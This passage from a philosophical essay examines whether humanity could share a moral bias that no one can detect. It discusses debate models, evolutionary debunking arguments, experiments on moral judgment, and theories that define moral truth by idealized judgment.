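If no argument ever rules out the true position, a debate that continues until one position is left must end at the truth. Debaters who agree before then may be wrong. In the example, at a density of 0.8, they could agree on any of 16 positions, only one of which is entirely correct.

Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, used the same framework to study how two debaters' tactics affect the accuracy of their beliefs. The pair usually did best when at least one of them was "bold", meaning that they argued from premises one debater accepted to a conclusion the same debater rejected. They did much worse when both used conservative tactics, which never force either debater to change their mind. Each debater wants to learn the truth but would prefer that the other revise their beliefs. Handfield and colleagues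 found that making debaters care more about truth sometimes leaves the pair less accurate.

In the basic version of this model, debaters use only arguments that don't rule out the true position. When Handfield and colleagues let them sometimes accept an argument that did rule it out, more debate could take them further from the truth, and the less argumentative tactics did better in long debates. Debaters who ruled out the true position and continued until only one was left would agree completely on a false one.

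The programmers could keep bad arguments out because they had chosen the truth themselves. Real debaters have to judge each argument by what seems right to them. Accepting "p, therefore q" means ruling out that p is true and q is false, and logic can't rule that out because the sentences in the model are logically independent. If distance biases everyone, "the child is far away, so letting the child die is less wrong" will seem like a good argument to all the debaters.

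### A false premise that nobody attacks

Betz's rules also imply that if everyone starts with the same false belief and no argument mentions it, the belief will survive the debate. Each argument rules out positions only because of their answers to other questions, so every open position has a twin, also open, that differs from it only on the false belief. A debater who has to move chooses the closer twin, which is always the one that keeps the false belief. With ten sentences, debate could lead everyone to the truth about nine and leave them all wrong about the tenth.

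An argument against a false belief may not remove it. Suppose everyone accepts p, which is false, and r, which is true. Someone then argues "r, therefore not p". Each debater must now give up p or r, and both changes are equally small. If they choose at random, about half will give up the true belief and keep the false one. The argument at least ends their agreement, and later arguments may help, but whether it removes the false belief depends on which belief people find harder to give up.

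### How slavery lost its defenders

Argument can nevertheless defeat errors that people almost everywhere once accepted. Aristotle described the just acquisition of slaves as a kind of hunting or war, and the Bible contains rules for how severely an owner may beat a slave. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* notes that the great wrongs of the past were often not obvious even to their victims. Yet over about two hundred years, every country made slavery illegal, and almost nobody now defends it.

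Hopster thinks that changes like this came about largely through appeals to consistency. People who thought it wrong to treat members of their own group a certain way had to explain why it was acceptable to treat outsiders that way. Reformers could use their correct belief about their own group to challenge their mistaken belief about outsiders. But he also cites research by Nigel Pleasants showing that people had questioned the morality of slavery well before the abolitionist movement gained strength. The movement succeeded once wage labour offered a workable alternative.

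Anyone who is sure that slavery is wrong has good reason to believe that argument, with help from economic change, can correct an error that nearly everyone makes. It is harder to say whether argument could correct an error that everyone makes, because slavery had critics, and victims who could speak, escape and rebel.

Huemer's account of reform offers some hope even for universal errors, because it requires only that some people are a little less biased than others. His example is John Locke, who argued that people of different religions should tolerate one another but could not accept toleration for atheists. Once society had accepted Locke's position, later reformers could argue for tolerating atheists too.

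Suppose the correct score for the distant child is 85, the usual score is 40, and in each generation a few reformers give a score 5 points higher than everyone else. If the reformers always win the argument, the usual score rises by 5 points each generation and reaches 85 after nine generations, even though nobody in the first generation gave a score above 45.

This works only if the less biased people tend to win. Ana gives the distant child 45 and Ben gives 35. If people like Ben won every argument by the same margin, the usual score would fall to zero in eight generations. Huemer expects the less biased to win because they are more rational, which makes them better at arguing, and because they are more likely to be writers, professors or leaders. He assumes that people who reason well in general are also less biased about morality. That may be true of biases that come from custom or self-interest,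 but intelligent people could have just as much of a bias that comes from human nature, and be better at defending it.

Hopster also argues that moral change came more often from groups demanding what they were owed than from wise individuals. If so, argument is least likely to correct errors about those who cannot take part in it. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention chickens, of which humans kill about 200 million a day, and people who don't yet exist. A distant child can hardly argue with Ana either.

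### Will future people converge?

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that, even under reasonably good conditions, most people with power are unlikely to eventually find the correct moral view and want to act on it.

They argue that people agree as much as they do today partly because they have reflected so little on morality. Two people who have each walked 10 metres from the same spot must still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. Future people may also change their own minds and bodies, which could make their moral views diverge even further.

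Advanced AI could help correct factual mistakes and errors in reasoning, and it may become better at ethics than any human. But people would start from different moral views and might choose different ways of reflecting. Many would want only advice that fits what they already believe, just as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook.

Their main argument considers both whether moral truth is independent of what people think and what follows if it isn't. If it is independent, it will probably seem strange or even alien to most people, who may refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. If it isn't, people would have to answer a huge number of open questions the same way to converge, such as which experiences are the most valuable and how much weight to give their first intuitions. Even two utilitarians who wanted to create as much happiness as possible could disagree about what kind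 of mind to create.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue convincingly that full agreement would be hard to reach, but if they are right, any agreement that did occur would be stronger evidence of moral truth. Suppose very different future minds had a 0.3 chance of converging if their judgment tracked the truth, and only a 0.05 chance otherwise. Their agreement would raise our confidence that their judgment tracked the truth from 0.50 to 0.86. We would first have to rule out other causes, such as social pressure or a single AI adviser everyone had consulted. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn of ideas so catchy that almost anyone who considers them adopts them and can't get rid of them.

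Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. People who hold the correct moral view could bargain with everyone else, even if they were a small minority, and each group might get most of what it wanted. This depends on their assumption that at least one person in a million finds the correct view and wants to act on it. If all humans shared a bias that survived reflection, no such minority would exist on the questions it affected.

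## Learning where moral judgments come from

People sometimes lose trust in a belief when they learn what caused it. If Ana believed a defendant was guilty because a coin came up heads, we could tell her belief was unjustified without knowing anything about the case. Many philosophers hope that psychology, history and evolutionary theory can expose biased moral judgments in the same way, by showing that these judgments depend on something irrelevant. We might then be able to discover a bias that all humans share before we know the moral truth.

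### How debunking arguments work

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the form these arguments take:

1. Some cause explains why people believe a claim.
2. That cause is "off track", meaning that it doesn't lead people towards the truth on this subject.
3. So people aren't justified in believing the claim.

For example, if a doting mother would admire her son's behavior just as much whatever he did, her admiration is no evidence that he behaved well.

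We can also learn the cause of a moral judgment from history. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they wanted, and most philosophers think our reluctance to plug in shows that pleasure isn't the only good. But many undergraduates don't find the example convincing, and Tim Mulgan points out that few of those students go on to become philosophers. The agreement among philosophers may come partly from who chooses to study philosophy.

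A debunking argument works only if the off-track cause fully explains the belief. Someone once suggested that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if the disease first drew his attention to the subject, he may have later found good reasons for his views. And a successful debunking argument shows only that a belief lacks support, so the mother's son may really be admirable.

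### Huemer's four sources of distortion

Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, uses debunking to improve moral intuition rather than to discredit it. He thinks all moral knowledge ultimately comes from intuitions, which are claims that seem true when we consider them, before any reasoning. But he accepts that sceptics have found four serious problems with them:

- *Conflict.* Most people think it is seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to keep one's clothes clean, but not to refuse to give to famine relief. They also think it doesn't matter morally how conspicuous someone's suffering is.
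- *Culture.* Most people in Western societies think polygamy is wrong, but one survey found 1,045 societies that practised it at least occasionally and only 186 that were strictly monogamous.
- *Evolution.* People tend to believe that they owe far more to their own children than to others, and that humans matter far more than animals. Natural selection would have rewarded these beliefs whether or not they were true.
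- *Self-interest and emotion.* Courts keep a defendant's relatives off the jury because their feelings might affect their judgment. People's feelings and interests could affect their moral intuitions in the same way.

Huemer argues that we can use information about where a moral judgment comes from without already knowing any moral truths. Suppose we learn from biology or anthropology that evolution or culture programmed us to think incest is wrong. This gives us what philosophers call an *undercutting defeater*, a reason to rely less on that intuition. It is not evidence that incest is acceptable. That evidence would have to come from other moral intuitions.

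Each distortion also pushes judgments in a predictable direction, so we can work out which intuitions are suspect. Huemer proposes four rules:

1. Look for many intuitions that fit together, and don't rely heavily on any single one.
2. Avoid intuitions that few people share or that favour one's own culture.
3. Distrust intuitions that favour behaviour that would help people reproduce.
4. Distrust intuitions that favour oneself.

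Rules 1 and 2 would not catch a bias shared by all humans, because the biased judgments could fit together and everyone would hold them. Rules 3 and 4 might catch it, and both count against the average score of 40 for letting the distant child die, because ancestors who spent their food on strangers' children would probably have left fewer descendants, and people who can afford to help save money by believing that they don't have to.

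But if we distrust the 40, we still don't know what to replace it with. Natural selection may also explain the 85 for the nearby child, since the children near our ancestors were often relatives, or the children of people who might return a favour. If we reject every score that evolution can explain, we may have to reject both.

### Why Huemer prefers formal intuitions

Huemer thinks some kinds of intuition are more vulnerable to these distortions than others. The claim "killing deformed infants is acceptable" provokes strong feelings, while "a being has a right to something only if it can desire it" provokes hardly any. Cultures have detailed rules about whom people may marry, but it is unclear what general theory of rights any culture has. Our distant ancestors also did little abstract reasoning, so evolution probably didn't give us biases about very abstract principles.

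A different weakness of abstract principles is that people test them only against typical cases. For example, it seems obvious that if one event caused another, the second wouldn't have happened without the first. But suppose two assassins shoot at the same man, and the first bullet to arrive kills him. That shot caused his death, but without it the other bullet would have killed him.

So Huemer gives special weight to *formal* intuitions, which limit what a moral theory can look like without calling anything good or bad. Here are three of his six examples:

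- If one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
- If two things are exactly alike in every nonmoral way, they are morally alike.
- If doing A is wrong and doing B is wrong, then doing both is wrong.

He thinks these intuitions come from understanding what "better" and "wrong" mean, and are unlikely to come from emotion, culture, evolution or self-interest.

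He shows how they could overturn a popular view. Many people believe that certain ways of harming a person are wrong even when they bring a slightly greater benefit to someone else. Suppose each of these two actions involves harm of that kind:

| | Effect on first person | Effect on second person |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | −1 | +2 |
| Action B | +2 | −1 |
| Both actions | +1 | +1 |

On the popular view, A is wrong and B is wrong. The formal principle then implies that doing both is wrong, but doing both leaves everyone better off. At least one of these beliefs has to go. Inconsistency alone can't show which, but if the formal principle is less likely to be biased, we have a reason to keep it. (Huemer leaves open whether the popular view could escape the problem, for instance by denying that B still counts as the forbidden kind of harm once someone has also done A.)

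This improves on simply keeping as many beliefs as possible. However, formal intuitions don't help with the two children. The cases differ in distance, which is a nonmoral difference, so the principle that exactly similar things are morally alike doesn't apply to them. The other principles are compatible with distance mattering and with it not mattering. Huemer accepts that formal intuitions can't produce a complete moral theory.

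People may also have biases that are not on Huemer's list. Stuart Rachels described a series of options that starts with a year of ecstasy, then two years of slightly weaker pleasure, then four years of still weaker pleasure, and so on. Most people think each option is better than the one before, but many deny that an enormously long period of barely noticeable pleasure is better than the year of ecstasy. Huemer would keep the principle that "better than" carries over from each step to the next, which makes the last option in the series better than the first. But if human minds find orderly rankings easier to think about, that principle might seem obvious to everyone whether or not it is true.

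### Experiments on order, wording and disgust

Experimenters can look for irrelevant influences directly, by changing one detail and seeing whether people's moral judgments change.

In 2012, Matthew Liao and colleagues tested a trolley problem called Loop. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. The side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley would still kill the five if the one person's body didn't stop it. Some participants judged Loop first, while others had already judged either an ordinary case with no loop or a case in which someone pushes a person off a bridge to stop the trolley. Yeo, in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, reports that people's judgments of Loop depended on which case, if any, they had seen before it.

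*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of experiments in this area, gives the number of participants as about 145. It compares 16 results on the effect of order from nine studies and concludes that the effect is probably real, although researchers seem to have published favourable results more often than unfavourable ones. Order matters most in difficult cases, and people are more willing to make later judgments stricter than more lenient.

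The review found only one study that directly tested wording. Half the participants read about a trolley problem in terms of who would die, and half in terms of who would be saved, though the outcomes were the same. In samples of 361 and 60 people, the wording had a large effect on whether participants agreed with diverting the trolley. But in research on other subjects, similar effects have disappeared when experimenters described the options more fully.

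Studies of disgust have held up worse. In one from 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgusted by a particular word, such as "often". The participants read about Dan, a student who "often picks" discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. About a third of those who felt disgust thought he had done something wrong. One wrote that "it just seems like he's up to something". But several attempts to repeat studies of disgust and cleanliness have failed, and the review concludes that the evidence doesn't support an effect.

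Some irrelevant influences on moral judgment are real, but in *Defending Moral Judgment*, Joshua May argues that sceptics who use them to discredit morality face a dilemma. Influences that are clearly irrelevant, such as the order of questions, are too weak to undermine most moral beliefs, while those strong enough to shape many of our beliefs, such as quick emotional reactions, aren't clearly irrelevant.

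Distance has a strong influence on the scores for the two children, so everything depends on whether it is irrelevant.

### Calling an influence irrelevant is a moral judgment

People's judgments change with order in the order experiment, and with distance in the scores for the two children. We count the effect of order as a bias because we already believe that order doesn't matter. To count the effect of distance as a bias, we would also have to believe that distance doesn't matter.

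Regina Rini argued in 2016 that this leads to a regress, which Yeo explains with her example of a cat. To find out whether a cat can recognise spiders, we might show it spiders and balls of dust and see which it pounces on. This test only works if we can recognise spiders ourselves. Similarly, to show that a psychological process misses moral truth, we have to rely on moral judgments of our own. If these resemble the judgments we are attacking, we should check them too, which takes further moral judgments, and so on.

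Yeo thinks we can stop the regress. One way is to rely on the concept of morality. If two cases are the same in every nonmoral way, they can't differ morally, so whether an act is permissible can't depend on when someone reads about it. Another way is to find a factual error behind the moral judgment. Yeo cites the philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill, who argues that sympathy is a poor guide to who is in pain. People attribute less pain to members of other groups, and some people have risked their lives to save robots.

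These replies work for some biases, but only partly for distance. The order of two questions isn't a feature of the act being judged, but distance is part of the situation, so the concept of morality doesn't rule out its being morally relevant. If people underestimated how much distant children suffer, correcting that mistake might raise the score of 40, but any part of the 45-point gap that didn't come from factual mistakes would remain.

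Joshua Greene offers an evolutionary explanation of that gap. He says that faraway children don't move us because our ancestors had no way to interact with faraway people. Suppose he is right. Whether people have made a mistake still depends on a moral premise:

| | Distance doesn't matter | Distance matters |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution explains the gap | The gap is an error | The gap may be accurate |
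| Evolution doesn't explain the gap | The gap is an error | The gap may be accurate |

Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, concludes that the evolutionary story is "idle" when we ask whether distance matters morally. Without knowing that story, we can already ask what the moral difference is between a drowning child in front of us and a starving child across the world. People who find no difference have all the reason they need to think they are mistaken in treating the two cases differently. Huemer likewise notes that Peter Singer relies on the intuition that distance is irrelevant when he criticises our neglect of distant people.

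Vavova is right about people who are already sure that distance doesn't matter. For anyone unsure, the evolutionary story can still change how much weight to give to human agreement. Suppose we start with even odds that distance matters. We think people would have a 0.9 chance of feeling that it matters if it does, and a 0.2 chance if it doesn't. When we find that they feel this way, our confidence that distance matters should rise to

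(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

Then biologists convince us that natural selection would have produced the same feeling with a probability of 0.9 even if distance didn't matter. Our confidence should fall back to 0.50.

This matches a view that Kahane quotes from Derek Parfit, who thought that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude neither supports nor undermines its justification, but does mean that we can't treat universal agreement as evidence. Kahane thinks this concedes too little, because if a belief rests only on an intuition that we would have whether or not the belief was true, then nothing supports the belief.

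So learning where a judgment came from can remove evidence for it even if we don't know the moral truth, but it can't show that the judgment is wrong. In the calculation, our confidence falls only to 0.50, because that is where it started.

### Extrapolating to zero bias

A statistician might hope to do more by using people who show an effect less strongly. Astronomers do something like this to correct for the atmosphere, which dims starlight. They measure a star's brightness at several heights in the sky, where its light passes through different thicknesses of air, and extrapolate to what it would be with no air.

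Suppose researchers could measure how quickly a person's sympathy fades with distance. They divide people into three groups, whose average fading ratings are 8, 6 and 4, and find that the groups give average scores of 30, 40 and 50 for letting the distant child die. The score rises 5 points for each point the rating falls. If the pattern continues, someone whose sympathy didn't fade at all would give a score of 70.

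But we can extrapolate to a judgment free of bias only if we know where zero bias lies:

| Assumption | Zero bias on the scale | Estimated true score |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy should fade as it does in the middle group | 6 | 40 |
| Sympathy should fade as it does in the least affected group | 4 | 50 |
| Sympathy shouldn't fade, and the scale captures all the fading | 0 | 70 |
| Sympathy shouldn't fade, and the scale misses 3 points of fading that everyone has | −3 | 85 |

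Astronomers can define "no air" without knowing how bright a star is, but we can't define "zero bias" without knowing how much distance matters morally, which is what we were trying to find out. (For the same reason, we could move the neutral point in crowd ratings without changing any rating.) People whose sympathy fades less with distance may be less biased, or they may be overlooking a morally important difference.

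Even with order effects, it is hard to say which judgment is free of bias. People's judgment of Loop when they see it first is not necessarily the unbiased one. Yeo notes that people may learn something from an earlier case, which could make their later judgment better.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

So far, we have doubted a few judgments while trusting others. But natural selection may have shaped all of our values. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) uses this possibility to argue against realism, the view that some truths about value don't depend on what anyone values.

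Her argument starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have endangered themselves and their young, and so left fewer descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help others that have groomed them or shared food.

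In Street's account, natural selection shaped simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a response, rather than complete moral judgments. These tendencies later influenced the judgments people make when they reflect. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel that killing another male's offspring was the right thing to do.

She then asks realists how these evolutionary pressures relate to the truth about value. They can say that there is no relation, or that there is one.

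*If there is no relation*, evolution has pushed our values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might land there by luck, but we would probably end up somewhere else.

A realist might answer that people can use reason to correct their values. Street replies that people always rely on some of their values to assess others. If evolution has distorted all of them, the values people use to make corrections are distorted too.

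Huemer thinks this is too pessimistic, because agreement between independent witnesses can reveal the truth even when most of them are wrong. If two out of six give the same licence plate number for a getaway car, and the other four each give a different one, the two are probably right. Similarly, even if only a third of our moral intuitions were correct, those might fit together while the rest conflicted.

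This works if mistaken intuitions differ from one another. But if the four mistaken witnesses had all looked at the same wrong car, they would agree on its number and outvote the two who were right. Values that evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce could fit together just as well.

*If there is a relation*, realists have to say what it is. They might say that natural selection favoured people who could recognise truths about value, as it favoured giraffes with long necks. Street calls this the *tracking account*. In her alternative, the *adaptive link account*, values helped our ancestors by making them respond usefully to their circumstances. Just as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface, the feeling that we should return a favour leads us to cooperate, which helps both sides. This explanation works whether or not we really should return favours. Street thinks it is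 clearer and simpler than the tracking account, and explains more about why people have these particular values.

She concludes that realism can't explain how our values came to be true, and that we should give it up. (The view she prefers belongs to "Defining moral truth by human judgment".)

Street's critics have questioned several of these steps. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the tracking account is more plausible than most philosophers think, because the three main objections to it are flawed. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* points out that an evolutionary explanation of mathematical beliefs would be incomplete if it left out people's grasp of mathematics, and the same may be true of ethics. In *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, Jessica Isserow notes that debunkers rely on a story about how our moral faculties could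 have evolved. Street herself says her argument depends on evolutionary speculations being roughly right.

Despite these doubts, Street's first premise matters to the problem of shared bias because it describes a cause that acted on the ancestors of every living human, and so could have left the same error in all of us.

### Vavova's reply

To show that evolution misled us, a debunker has to show that the values it favoured differ from the true ones. Vavova argues that this is impossible if the debunker has also asked us to set aside all our moral beliefs.

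If we may not assume any moral truths, not even that pain is bad, then for all we know morality could be about anything, including exactly what evolution made us care about. We can't tell whether evolution made our moral judgments mistaken, because we have no idea which judgments would be correct.

If we may assume some moral truths, we can check, at least in part, whether evolution gave us accurate moral beliefs. If pain is bad and survival is good, our evolved beliefs about them are correct. If racial discrimination is wrong, and natural selection made people suspicious of those who look different, then we have found a particular bias, but no general reason to give up our moral beliefs.

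A debunker could answer that we don't always have to know the truth to recognise a bad way of finding it. Suppose Ben spins a roulette wheel to guess which of 37 numbers has just come up on a wheel in another city. We know he has only a 1 in 37 chance of being right, even though we don't know what came up.

We can calculate the chance that a fair wheel lands on a given number because all its numbers are equally likely. To calculate the chance that evolution led us to the right values, we would have to know which values could be correct and how likely each was. Street says that there are infinitely many coherent value systems, so it would be a striking coincidence if ours were the right one. That follows only if we start by assuming that ours is no more likely to be correct than the others. The answer therefore depends on the prior, as does any estimate of a shared bias.

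Vavova's argument therefore succeeds against the claim that evolution shows most of our moral beliefs to be false. It is less successful against the weaker claim that, because of evolution, our agreement is no evidence that those beliefs are true. The debunker can defend this weaker claim with only the premise that natural selection would have given us the same beliefs whether or not they were true.

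She also proposes, as a rule of thumb, that the more ambitious a debunking argument is, the weaker it tends to be. An argument is ambitious if it casts doubt on beliefs we would need for judging its evidence, however many or few they are. An argument that doesn't can be very strong. In experiments, people judged identical CVs more favourably when the name at the top was stereotypically white. Almost everyone agrees that a name isn't a qualification, so this is good evidence of bias. It is much harder to get evidence of a bias that affects all our moral beliefs.

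### Does the value of survival close the gap?

Something other than moral truth could have made our moral beliefs match it, so realists don't have to say that the truth caused those beliefs. David Enoch takes this approach in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*. He assumes that survival, or whatever else evolution "aims" at, is "at least somewhat good", as Vavova quotes him. Natural selection favours creatures that value survival. So if survival is good, selection pushed our ancestors' moral beliefs roughly towards the truth, even though the truth did not influence selection.

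Enoch's argument explains how our moral beliefs could correlate with moral truth without a miracle. But it depends on the moral premise that survival is good, which natural selection would have made attractive whether or not it was true. In a world where survival had no value, the creatures that evolved would still tend to believe that survival is good, and their philosophers could use the same argument word for word to conclude that their values were reliable.

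Street objects that such arguments assume what they are supposed to defend. Enoch could reply that every defence of our most basic beliefs has to start from some of them. This reply is reasonable, but it means his argument shows only that realism can explain our moral knowledge if we have any. It doesn't independently confirm that we do.

Even if we accept that survival is good, we can't settle how wrong it is to let the distant child die. Natural selection mostly favoured concern for ourselves, our relatives and people who could help us. If everyone has equally strong reasons to care about every child's survival, Enoch's premise suggests that we have the right general idea but apply it too narrowly. If people have stronger reasons to care about those near them, our judgments may be accurate.

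### Perception and induction

Those who trust moral judgment often point out, as Irikefe did with eye tests, that we can't independently check all our senses either. Vavova argues that to try, we would have to set aside everything we have learned through them. That includes the theory of evolution, so the debunker would lose their own evidence.

Induction, or reasoning from past cases to new ones, has the same problem. Every tiger that people have met has eaten meat, so we expect the next one to as well. If we defend this inference by saying that such reasoning has worked before, we are using induction again. Natural selection also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common reply to Street, that if her argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for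 belief, a conclusion that is much harder to accept.

This comparison shows that the lack of an independent check can't by itself make a belief unreasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, defenders of moral knowledge assume by default that we know some moral truths. The view still has prominent supporters. Timothy Williamson holds in a 2025 book that we know many moral truths that don't depend on our minds, as Clarke-Doane (2026) discusses in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*.

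But perception differs from moral judgment, as Huemer illustrates in a later summary of his paper, also called *Revisionary Intuitionism*. To explain why seeing tigers helped our ancestors, we have to mention that tigers were usually there when they saw them. To explain why feeling obliged to feed their children helped them, we need to mention only that fed children were more likely to survive, not that the obligation was real.

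If we trust our senses, we can use what we learn through them to explain well why they are mostly accurate. This explanation is circular, but we could have found that our senses were unreliable, and we do sometimes find errors, such as everyone misjudging the size of the moon near the horizon. Even if we trust our moral judgment, evolutionary theory gives us no comparable explanation of why it is accurate unless we add a moral premise such as Enoch's. The comparison with perception therefore justifies starting from our moral judgments, but not trusting them as much as we trust our senses.

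### How much doubt is reasonable?

Agreement about moral judgments can't rule out a bias that all humans share, but it isn't evidence of one either. A sceptic who says we should stop trusting all moral judgments therefore needs some other reason to think that such a bias is very likely.

Finding no sign of bias in our moral judgments can't reassure us if the bias would leave no sign. This is a problem for the view that we should keep full confidence in those judgments until we have evidence of error, though that view does avoid doubting everything just because we might be wrong. All humans share some visual illusions, so we can't reasonably treat a shared moral illusion as impossible.

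Between these views, we can reduce our confidence according to how probable we think the bias is. Suppose we would be 95 percent sure of a moral judgment if we could rule out a shared bias. Let b be the probability that a bias would have produced this judgment whether or not it was true. If there is such a bias, the judgment tells us nothing, and we return to what we would have believed without it, say 50 percent. Our confidence should then be

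(1 − b) × 0.95 + b × 0.5

A bias that made the judgment certain to be wrong would do more damage:

| Probability of a bias | Confidence if the bias makes the judgment uninformative | Confidence if the bias makes the judgment wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

If we would otherwise be certain, and the bias would make us wrong, our confidence should fall by the probability that we have the bias. In other cases, it should fall by less.

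This is the most reasonable of the three responses, because it neither ignores the possibility of a shared bias nor treats it as a fact. Its weakness is that people can't work out b from the judgments. They have to estimate it, and they may tend to overrate their own moral sense.

Learning where judgments come from can at least help us avoid using the same b for everything. The belief that we owe little to distant strangers saves us money and may have helped our ancestors reproduce, so it deserves a fairly high b. The belief that we owe something to people who can never repay us has neither advantage, so it may deserve a lower one. (It isn't beyond suspicion, since it could be an extension of feelings that evolved to protect our families.)

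A shared bias also affects many judgments at once. Suppose Ana has made ten judgments about distant people and thinks each has a 20 percent chance of being biased. If the biases were independent, the chance that all ten were unbiased would be only about 11 percent. If one possible bias about distance affects either all ten or none, there is an 80 percent chance that none are biased and a 20 percent chance that all are.

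## Defining moral truth by human judgment

So far, we have assumed that moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about it. If human judgment partly determines moral truth instead, then there are some moral errors that all humans cannot share, and we don't need an outside check to rule them out.

In the crudest version of this idea, an act is exactly as wrong as people on average think it is, so the truth about the distant child is 40. Hardly anyone defends this, because it implies that slavery was acceptable wherever nearly everyone accepted it. The serious versions define moral truth by the judgments people would make after some kind of improvement.

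### Three ways to tie truth to judgment

David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, proposed that something is valuable if and only if we would value it under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that to value something, in Lewis's sense, is to want to want it, so a smoker who wishes the craving would go away doesn't value smoking. Conditions are ideal when we have imagined the thing well enough to know what it would be like. "We" may include everyone, or only the speaker if people's dispositions differ enough.

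Michael Smith set stricter conditions in *The Moral Problem* (1994). According to his restatement of the theory in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), a state of the world is desirable if everyone would want it for its own sake once their beliefs and desires were beyond reasoned criticism. Such people would have no false beliefs, imagine things vividly, and have desires that form a coherent whole. If they didn't agree, nothing would be desirable. Smith now thinks his original argument for this theory "leads to a dead end", but he defends a similar theory on different grounds.

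Sharon Street, whose Darwinian dilemma led her to give up independent moral truth, defends *constructivism*. *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (Street, 2010) explains this view in terms of the practical standpoint, the point of view of someone who already values things. On this view, a claim about what people have reason to do is true if it follows from that standpoint. Suppose Ana values children's lives equally wherever they are, and hasn't noticed that her score of 45 for the distant child conflicts with this. Her score is then mistaken by her own values. If she values nearness for its own sake, her score may not be mistaken.

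Other philosophers start from the meaning of moral words. Frank Jackson holds that words like "wrong" get their meaning from the network of moral opinions that people share, which he calls folk morality. Since people are still revising this network, he appeals to *mature* folk morality, the network they would have after full debate and reflection. "Wrong" then refers to whatever property best fits the word's place in the mature network. Under Donald Davidson's more general *principle of charity*, we can't interpret what people mean unless we take most of their beliefs to be true.

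### What the definitions do to the model

We can divide the shared bias on a case into the part that idealization would remove, Rⱼ, and the part that would survive it, Uⱼ. The average ordinary judgment Mⱼ and the average judgment under ideal conditions Iⱼ are then

Mⱼ = Tⱼ + Rⱼ + Uⱼ

Iⱼ = Tⱼ + Uⱼ

If moral truth is independent of us, even unlimited judgments made under ideal conditions would reveal only the sum of Tⱼ and Uⱼ. But if we define Tⱼ as Iⱼ, then Uⱼ is zero by definition in every case, and the ideal judgments identify the truth.

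In an earlier example, people gave the distant child an average score of 40, and the score rose to 50 once they learned that distant children suffer as much as nearby ones. Suppose that no other improvement would change it:

| | Truth | Bias that idealization removes | Bias that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent truth, distance doesn't matter | 85 | −10 | −35 |
| Independent truth, distance matters | 50 | −10 | 0 |
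| Truth defined by ideal judgment | 50 | −10 | 0, by definition |

People can still be wrong under these views. Everyone who gives a score of 40 is wrong by 10 points, and Lewis denied that whatever we think about value is automatically true. The views differ from realism over the other 35 points, which a realist may count as an error but Lewis could not.

The definition also makes it easier to extrapolate from biased judgments to unbiased ones. We couldn't do this with sympathy that fades with distance, because we would have to know how much fading was correct. But we can say what it is to have no false beliefs about children's suffering without settling any moral question. If people gave an average score of 40 when they had corrected none of their factual mistakes, 44 when they had corrected 40 percent, and 48 when they had corrected 80 percent, we could estimate that fully informed people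 would give 50. The trend might change after 80 percent, but more data would help with that.

The theories have different implications when people disagree even at their best. Suppose that, at their best, Ana would give the distant child 55 and Ben would give 45. If Smith's conditions apply to wrongness too, neither score is correct, and no other score is either. For Street, truth may depend on the person, so 55 could be right for Ana and 45 for Ben. In that case, a *personal* bias that survives idealization is not an error either.

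Davidson's principle is weaker because it limits the total amount of error without ruling out error on any particular question. Suppose explorers meet people who use the word "blick" to condemn letting nearby children die, but rarely apply it to letting distant ones die. If the explorers translate "blick" as "wrong", they may have to conclude that these people are mistaken about distance, but if they translate it as "wrong, allowing for distance", the people are right. Charity is a reason to prefer the second translation, but only one among many, and these people's view about distance could still be among the minority of their beliefs that are false. The principle does rule out the possibility that every human moral judgment is the opposite of the truth.

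### Wrong even at our best

If Lewis is right, we couldn't be wrong about what we owe distant children once we all knew the facts and thought as well as we could. Yet it seems to make sense to say that we might still be wrong.

Lewis accepted this consequence. *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* (Svavarsdóttir 2020) quotes his defence that when we investigate what is valuable, we ignore the possibility that it differs from what we are disposed to value, and that his theory explains why we ignore it, because "no such possibility exists". He challenged critics to describe in detail how some specific thing could be valuable even though we were not disposed to value it.

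Svavarsdóttir offers two counterexamples. One is a person who cares a lot about having spotless surroundings but doubts that this is of great value. Lewis could reply that this person wants cleanliness without wanting to want it. The other is religious believers who might think that God's purposes make something valuable even though no human would care about it, however well they understood it. They don't seem to be confused about what "valuable" means. Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis hasn't shown that his theory captures our ordinary concept of value, though someone could defend it as a proposal to change the concept.

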